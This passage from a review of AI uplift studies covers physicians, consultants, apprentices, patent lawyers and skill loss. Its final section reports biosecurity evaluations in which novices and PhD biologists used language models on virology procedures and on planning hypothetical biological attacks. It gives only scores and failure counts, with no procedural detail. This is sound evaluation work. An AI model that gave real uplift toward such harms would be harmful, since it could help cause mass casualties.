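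*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* describes a randomised trial in which 249 doctors in three countries worked through written cases with or without GPT-4o. GPT-4o raised scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, which narrowed the gap between Kenyan and Dutch doctors. But scores became more spread out among Indonesian doctors and less so among Kenyan ones, so AI can narrow the gap between countries while widening the gap between doctors within one of them.

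A trial in Pakistan found a larger gain. According to CW Pakistan, a trade magazine, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources. The 58 doctors had first taken a course on using AI, which may have made them better at using it than the Americans in the 2023 trial. Neither trial shows whether junior doctors gain more than senior doctors in the same country.

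Evidence on treatment decisions is also thin. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial with 92 doctors, only 25 of whom were residents. Twelve of the residents were given GPT-4 and 13 were not, far too few to detect a difference between junior and senior doctors' gains unless it was very large.

### Speed and patients' health

More accurate answers to written cases don't necessarily mean faster care or healthier patients. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists worked about 4% slower with the AI's estimates. Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The time difference was similar for residents and attendings, and just as uncertain.

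*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many scans a month but spent about as long on each one, and patients' death rate did not change. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking it less carefully.

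The strongest evidence on patients' health comes from Kenya, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, provide much of the basic care. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without AI Consult, an AI tool that checks an officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had already studied the tool across 39,849 visits at the same chain of clinics.

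Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged that officers with the AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the AI did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

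Officers often didn't follow good advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics seem to have been more willing to change their minds. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that they changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after feedback from a language model.

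The Kenyan trial included no doctors or nurses, so we can't learn from it whether they would have gained more or less than clinical officers. With only 196 treatment failures among more than 9,000 patients, even a trial this large would have little chance of detecting whether AI helps the patients of new or experienced officers more.

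## Can AI let people do work they were not trained for, and do they keep the skill?

AI can help people do much better at work outside their training, especially when that work is close to something they already know. It is less certain whether they can later do the work without AI, and this seems to depend on how they used it. Most of the studies of doctors, programmers and support agents provide little evidence about work outside people's training, because the participants were doing their own jobs.

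### Consultants doing data science

In an experiment at BCG, the consulting firm from the jagged frontier study, consultants tried to do the work of data scientists. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* that most of them had no coding experience. Some, chosen at random, got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group got 20 minutes of training on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and on other public resources.

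Each consultant was assigned two of three tasks, on coding, statistics and prediction, and had 90 minutes for each. BCG would normally give such work to a data scientist. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could do and explain many parts but needed human input at several steps. Data scientists did the tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Overall, they still did worse than the data scientists. Those who started with some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but scored far below them on prediction.

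The control group could use the internet, so these gains are uplift beyond what internet access alone provides. The trial's main weakness is its high dropout. It enrolled 986 consultants (the abstract gives a sample of 573), but only 487 submitted work on the tasks. If ChatGPT encouraged weaker consultants to finish, for example, those who submitted work with and without it would no longer be comparable. The data scientists also had no AI, so we don't know how far ahead they would have been if everyone had used it.

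### Near and distant outsiders

*Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology firm, in which 78 employees each came up with an idea for an article for the company's website and then wrote it. The experiment compared writers who did this regularly with two other groups. One was marketing specialists from the same department, who knew roughly what the writers did but had never written an article. The other was software developers and data scientists, who had no background in marketing or writing. Access to AI was assigned at random, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

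| Group | Ideas, without AI | Ideas, with AI | Articles, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, the marketing specialists and technologists matched the writers on ideas. On articles, AI brought the marketing specialists almost level with the writers but did not help the technologists, who scored 3.42 without it. The experiment was small, with about 13 people in each combination of job and AI access if the groups were equal in size, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are too small to interpret. The gap of more than half a point between the technologists and the others is less likely to be due to chance.

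Many technologists simply pasted the AI's text into their articles. This had worked well in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but IG's executives seem to have wanted something the AI's first draft lacked.

A much larger trial tested people who were already close to having the training for the work. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools in Germany. Because the national curriculum sets out what these apprentices learn, the researchers could choose one task within their training and two beyond it that belong to the work of junior software or network engineers. They randomly gave apprentices either a ChatGPT Pro account or no internet access.

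AI raised apprentices' scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond their curriculum and by up to 44 points on the task within it. Part of the effect came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank. AI most increased the share who submitted any real answer on the task that apprentices without AI found hardest. This partly answers Lichtinger's point that most experiments can't show whether AI leads novices to try new kinds of work.

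Brosch and colleagues gave the control group no internet access because apprentices take their exams without it. The gains would probably have been smaller if the control group had been able to use a search engine. No engineers did the tasks, so we can't tell whether the apprentices reached a professional level.

The apprentices' earlier schooling made no consistent difference to how much they gained. Those whose self-rated AI skills were above the median generally gained more. Skill in using the tool mattered, not knowledge of how the technology works.

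### Why distance matters

AI often does only the middle of an unfamiliar job. The user still has to decide what to ask for and what a good result would look like, notice errors, and complete any steps the AI leaves unfinished. A marketing specialist can do much of this for an article because they have read hundreds and know what the company wants to sell.

The IG researchers reached a similar explanation after interviewing participants. People choosing an idea only had to recognise whether a topic was good enough, but writing the article required knowing which of the AI's sentences to keep, and the technologists didn't know that. The researchers call this limit the "AI wall". This is plausible, but the technologists may also have cared less than the marketing staff about writing a good article.

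Even when AI does the core work well, a job can fail at the steps around it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job has three steps: framing the task, doing the core work, and checking and finishing the result. The job fails if any step fails. The AI can do the core work correctly 90% of the time for anyone, but it doesn't help with the other two steps.

| Person | Frames the task correctly | Does the core work, without and with AI | Checks and finishes correctly | Whole job succeeds, without and with AI |
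|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 90%, 90% | 95% | 81%, 81% |
| Near outsider | 90% | 30%, 90% | 80% | 22%, 65% |
| Distant outsider | 50% | 10%, 90% | 30% | 1.5%, 13.5% |

The chance of success is the chances of completing each of the three steps, multiplied together. For the near outsider, that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 22% without AI and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 65% with it. AI triples the near outsider's chance, bringing it close to the specialist's. It multiplies the distant outsider's chance by nine, but the distant outsider still fails about six times out of seven.

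If a newer AI could also check and finish the work correctly 90% of the time, the near outsider's chance would rise from 65% to 73%, while the distant outsider's would triple to about 41%. So distance from the field should matter less as AI takes over the steps around the core work. Wiles and colleagues deliberately tested GPT-4 on tasks it couldn't complete alone, and newer models could probably do many more of those surrounding steps.

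People who know too little can also make the AI's work worse. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes an evaluation of professional tasks done with AI agents. The most skilled quarter of workers did better than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in only 27%. Workers' skill was ranked using these same results, which exaggerates the difference.

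### Which part of the job does the AI take?

Whether automation opens a job to newcomers depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that removing a job's hardest tasks lowers the expertise it requires, so more people can do it and pay falls. Removing the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay rises. Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated.

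Accounting clerks are the main example. Computers took over much of their routine work, such as recording transactions, and left mostly problems that require specialist knowledge. In the United States, the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks, by contrast, were left mainly with counting and shelving goods, and their numbers nearly tripled while their pay fell.

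Many other things changed between 1980 and 2018. Another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge. But they found the same pattern across 303 occupations, so it probably isn't specific to these two.

The framework helps explain why AI seems to open some jobs and not others. For IG's marketing specialists, writing was the hard part of producing an article, and the AI did enough of it that their existing judgement could cover the rest. But when AI drafts a legal document, someone still has to find the mistakes. That can take more expertise than writing a routine draft, and junior lawyers have traditionally built that expertise by writing drafts.

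### Do people learn from work they do with AI?

After the data science tasks at BCG, both groups answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the consultants who had used it did any better, despite their much higher scores on the tasks. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes someone stronger only while they wear it. Two 90-minute sessions are not much time to learn data science, so the lack of a lasting gain isn't very surprising. More worryingly, the ChatGPT users became worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, so some practice with an AI can apparently leave people trusting it too much.

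People can also learn less with AI than they would have alone. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were experienced programmers but novices at Trio. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

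Developers who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not (p = 0.01). The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports in its summary that the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned this skill.

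Quiz scores among the AI users differed greatly depending on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of them into six small groups. The twelve who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve, who asked it to explain its code or asked only about concepts, averaged about 69%, much the same as people who worked without AI. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the second twelve may have been more interested in learning.

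The German apprentices did not show this loss. They answered four questions without AI after each task, and those who had just used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the control group, and better on several tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Shen and Tamkin gave everyone instructions and worked examples, so developers without AI could learn by struggling through the task. Apprentices without AI had no internet and often didn't submit an answer, and people learn very little when they get stuck at the start. AI may therefore help people learn from tasks they couldn't have managed alone, but hold back learning on tasks they could have.

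Longer studies of students also suggest that how people use AI matters, as it seemed to in the Argentine experiment. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had it scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In an experiment by Reyes, university students retained what they learned with AI for at least a week. When they wrote without AI a week later, those who had used it to explain concepts had improved more than those who had used it to generate text.

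### Patent lawyers after three months

Most of these studies lasted a few hours and tested people minutes later. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers an AI writing tool from Google and gave the other 43 none. A patent application includes claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects, and a careless word in a claim can make the patent much weaker.

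The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes after about 10 days and again after about 90. Those in the AI group could use the tool. At the end, everyone also reviewed and corrected a draft full of mistakes, this time without AI. Patent attorneys from another firm scored the work without knowing who had used the tool.

Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, reports that drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. The tool mostly reduced the number of weak drafts and did not produce many more excellent ones. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) seemed to gain more than senior ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

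The pattern was different on the review without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them got poor or good scores, and fewer got middling ones, than juniors in the control group.

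In an interview, Autor called AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). On this view, lawyers must understand patents well before they can learn from an AI's suggestions. A senior lawyer can see why a suggested claim is better or worse than their own, while a junior may just accept it.

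The evidence for that is much thinner than the phrase suggests. Only 91 lawyers finished all the tasks. The two groups lost people at almost the same rate (31% with AI and 33% without), which is reassuring, though different kinds of people could still have left each group. The bigger problem is that only 24 juniors did the final review, 17 who had used AI and 7 who had not. If scores vary by about one standard deviation within each group, the standard error of the difference between them is:

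√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

The margin of error is about 0.9 either way, so the true effect on juniors could be a gain as large as the seniors' or a substantial loss. The change in the spread of juniors' scores is also weak evidence, because the comparison group had only seven people.

The review task may also have favoured the AI users, because everyone corrected a draft that an AI had written. Three months of working with AI text could teach a lawyer to spot the kinds of mistakes an AI makes. That might be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their judgement of patents in general.

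The original plan would have provided stronger evidence. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's registration, allowed for up to 350 participants, who would review drafts at the start and the end. The finished trial had fewer than half that number and only one review task, so it could not measure how each lawyer's judgement had changed. Google also paid for the trial, made the tool and employed all of Autor's co-authors, and the law firms regularly do patent work for Google. Blind scoring protects against some of the bias these ties could cause.

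Even the juniors in this trial were qualified lawyers, so the results concern how professionals develop. The results are weak evidence about someone with no legal training who uses AI to write a patent.

### Can experts lose skills they already have?

Riva and colleagues distinguish "never-skilling", failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work, from "deskilling", losing a skill one already had. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. Scientific American reports that the doctors in the study had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they got an AI system that highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The system was available only on some days.

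In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of about a fifth. They may have got used to waiting for the system to point things out.

But the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so other changes could explain the fall. The patients who came on days without AI may have been younger or healthier than earlier patients, and so had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a reason to run a proper trial of deskilling, but Riva and colleagues also caution that it doesn't establish that AI caused any deskilling.

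If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains among senior patent lawyers. The colonoscopy system detected small growths on a screen, which was the skill the doctors had been practising. The lawyers still had to read and judge the text their tool produced, so they may have kept practising the skill that the final task tested.

### When lost learning matters

Whether it matters that people don't learn depends partly on how often they will have to work without the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who never uses AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time. Someone who relies on it succeeds 80% of the time with it and 40% without it. If the AI is available for a share *q* of tasks, relying on it is better when:

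80*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 60

This is true whenever *q* is above 50%, so a tool that works on most days is worth relying on even if people lose some skill. But the tasks people face without the AI may be the ones that matter most, such as keeping a hospital running during a computer failure. If failing at those tasks does ten times the usual harm, the AI has to be available for more than about 91% of tasks to be worth relying on.

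The calculation assumes that people know when the AI isn't working. An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer often isn't, and someone who never learned the work may not notice it. The loss Shen and Tamkin found in people's ability to find errors is therefore more worrying than a similar loss in their ability to write code would be, because the AI can write the code but people may still have to catch its mistakes.

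In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. If so, a junior who never becomes good at drafting may lose less than earlier generations would have. However, Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that US Patent and Trademark Office guidance still requires practitioners to check the accuracy of what they submit. Firms therefore need people who can review a draft, and today's reviewers learned to review partly by drafting. Olga Pirog, who used to lead data and AI work at IG Group, worries that companies that hire only experts to edit AI output will have no way to train the next experts.

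Nobody knows yet how common this problem is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but they cover few people. Data from AI companies cover millions of users but don't record what they could do alone. Reliable AI would make the question less important for many skills, as has happened with long division, which few people now need to do by hand.

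Lasting skill matters least to someone who needs to do a job only once. A shop owner who wants one stock-tracking program, or a novice doing one piece of laboratory work, can finish without learning anything if the AI stays available until the end. But if the AI stops helping halfway through, they may be unable to finish, whereas an expert could carry on more slowly.

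## In trials on dangerous biology, how much does AI add for novices and for trained biologists?

AI has helped novices a great deal with biology questions at a computer, and much less, if at all, with work in a laboratory. It has also helped people with biology PhDs write better plans, though graders still found serious flaws in the plans. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether AI helps trained biologists in the lab.

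Researchers can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins such as exam questions, written plans or harmless laboratory work. Each leaves out part of what a real attempt would take, and a gain on one may not carry over to the others.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of questions and tasks, all with some relevance to biosecurity, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. In the control condition, they could search the internet but not use AI. In the other, they could also use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

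Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and no AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, either with AI or without it.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and they did better with it on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a long design task, where they scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had received the key research paper for that task, so the AI had less left to find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

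Four of the sets had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts still did better on molecular biology, scoring about 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

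But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time. We therefore can't tell from this result what would happen if both groups had AI.

The AI alone often did better than the novices who were using it. On the molecular biology test it scored 49%, nearly twice the novices' score. A novice who had copied its answers would have done better on most of the tests, and people who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. The earlier model of discernment predicts this result when someone with little knowledge rejects good answers from an accurate AI.

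The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some caution is needed because a few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early.

AI also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. A confident mistake loses one mark on an exam, but it can waste weeks in a long laboratory project.

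### Why 4.16 times the odds isn't 4.16 times the accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 for novices with AI is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), although their abstract describes these novices as 4.16 times "more accurate".

Someone who is right 5% of the time gives one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 right answers for every 19 wrong ones. That is 4.16 out of 23.16, or about 18%, which differs slightly from the reported 17% because of rounding. Accuracy therefore rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

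When success is rare, the two measures are close. When it's common, they are far apart.

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy at 4.16 times the odds | Accuracy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 86% | 1.4 |

An expert who starts at 60% and a novice who starts at 5% could therefore have the same odds ratio, even though the novice's accuracy more than triples and the expert's rises by less than half. The odds ratio of 4.16 is also not directly comparable with the main figure from the largest laboratory trial, which is a ratio of success rates.

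### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet with AI blocked. The developers' safety filters were off, so they can't explain a lack of uplift.

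Participants received goals and a fully equipped lab, but no instructions for reaching the goals. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks were the core of the trial because together they resemble the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports success rates for each task.

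| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

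The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Hong and colleagues cite the forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters overestimated both how much AI would help and how well novices would do without it.

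Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. One or two unusually able people could also swing the result. If success at assembling DNA had been independent of success at producing the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were two to three times as high, so the same few people tended to succeed at both tasks.

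After the main analysis found no difference, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They estimate a chance of about 86% that AI helped at all. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI probably helped these novices somewhat, but an effect as large as the one on exam questions looks unlikely.

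Participants who used the AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Two fifths of those with AI never showed it an image, although a photo of a failing experiment might have helped it find the problem. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find the AI less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

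METR (2026), whose staff helped to run the trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one process, so a novice working alone would face more obstacles. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better than most participants did.

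### Was it bad advice or unskilled hands?

A reanalysis published in November 2026 suggests that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and struggle to put into words, is only part of the explanation for the trial's results. One popular reading had been that laboratory work depends on this knowledge, so a chatbot can't help much however clever it becomes.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND read participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one step in the DNA task, choosing the right pieces to assemble, which people do entirely at a computer. A language model should be most useful at this step because it requires no manual skill.

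Sixty people with AI requested materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of them used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, although many had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. This put the success rate at 21% and made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

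We can use this to roughly estimate what better advice might have achieved. If all 60 people had reached the bench with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group, and AI would have looked clearly helpful. This estimate is probably too high, because people who picked the right pieces were probably also more careful in the lab.

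Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better, so novices may gain more in a repeat of the trial. But this evidence comes from checking the models' advice, not from testing it with people, and more than half of these participants failed even with a workable plan. Better advice on one step also can't help someone who is stuck on another, and only about one in six people in the whole trial produced the virus.

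### Two smaller laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a routine three-day biology task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first try, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time.

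After a second try, four people with AI had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear because the paper reports three successes but describes only two. Specialists also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so we can't tell from the pilot how many novices would have finished alone. The AI also made errors about the physical setting. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

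Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller pilot from 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit from it.

### Trained biologists writing plans

OpenAI published the best-known early trial with experts in January 2024. The trial tested whether GPT-4 improved people's answers to tasks about biological threats, and included 50 people with PhDs in biology and 50 students who had taken some biology. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences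 was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 helped either group, or that it helped experts more.

Anthropic has since run a series of trials in which biologists with PhDs write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. It reports the results in system cards, the documents AI companies publish about the testing of each new model. Graders score each procedure and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

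According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, biologists with that model scored 1.97 times as high as biologists with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, both earlier models. Critical failures averaged 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7, 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5. The comparison between models is rough because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Each ratio uses that trial's own control group, which partly corrects for the difference.

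Biologists with Opus 4.5 earned about two thirds of the available points. Given the ratio, those without AI must have earned only about one third, so the task was hard.

In the next round, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), twelve biologists with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten others with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, more than the Opus 4.5 group had. Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

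A simple calculation illustrates how someone can improve a lot and still be very unlikely to succeed. Suppose that each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of *f* failures, the chance of avoiding all of them is:

(1 − *f*/18)¹⁸

This gives a chance of success of about 0.09% for an average of 5.8 failures and 0.7% for an average of 4.3, so cutting the failures by a quarter makes success eight times as likely. At an average of 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic had said it would treat as notable, the chance would be 15%. Real failures are not independent, and some people are much better than average, so these figures aren't estimates of the true chance. They do suggest that progress could look slow for a long time and then speed up, because removing the last few failures raises the chance of success the most.

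Mythos Preview did just as well without a biologist, averaging 4.0 critical failures over five attempts on its own with extra software tools. On this task, the biologists' training apparently added little to what the model could already do, much like the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both much improved by the AI and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

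Anthropic has run similar planning trials with non-experts. It reports that they wrote much better plans and made fewer critical errors with the Claude 4 models than with the internet alone. A comparable experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, so the change probably reflects better models.

### How expert were the experts?

The PhD biologists in the Mythos Preview trials had deep training in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. They were not necessarily trained in the task, so by the definition used here many of them were more like near outsiders, such as the marketing specialists who wrote articles at IG Group. Their gains show how much AI helps a well-trained scientist who moves into a neighbouring field, which may be more than it helps someone who already works in that field.

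Two exercises directly compared specialists with other biologists. Both had the defensive aim of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each biologist worked with an expert in using AI, and every team had the same model.

In the first exercise, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

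In a repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1, described in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, two specialist teams instead scored marginally higher than three generalist teams. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones, though, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems that the model had not mentioned.

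Five or six teams are far too few for a firm conclusion, and one talented microbiologist could have decided either result. Every team had AI, so the exercises didn't measure how much it helped. Still, both results fit the idea that a strong model narrows the gap between specialists and other trained biologists. A generalist with a PhD may know enough to judge most of the AI's suggestions, and a partner who knew the AI well supplied the skill in using it.

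People with less relevant training seem to have done worse. Five teams of non-experts used Mythos 5 to plan a hypothetical attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic gave research fellows with science backgrounds a similar exercise using Mythos 5.1, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible. Specialists who worked through scenarios with the same models mostly rated the results feasible.

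That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the specialists were rating scenarios they had developed themselves. Anthropic also assumes that experts can find credible routes to such harms without AI, so a feasible plan may come more from the expert than from the model. When Anthropic asked specialists how much Mythos Preview had added, the typical answer was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

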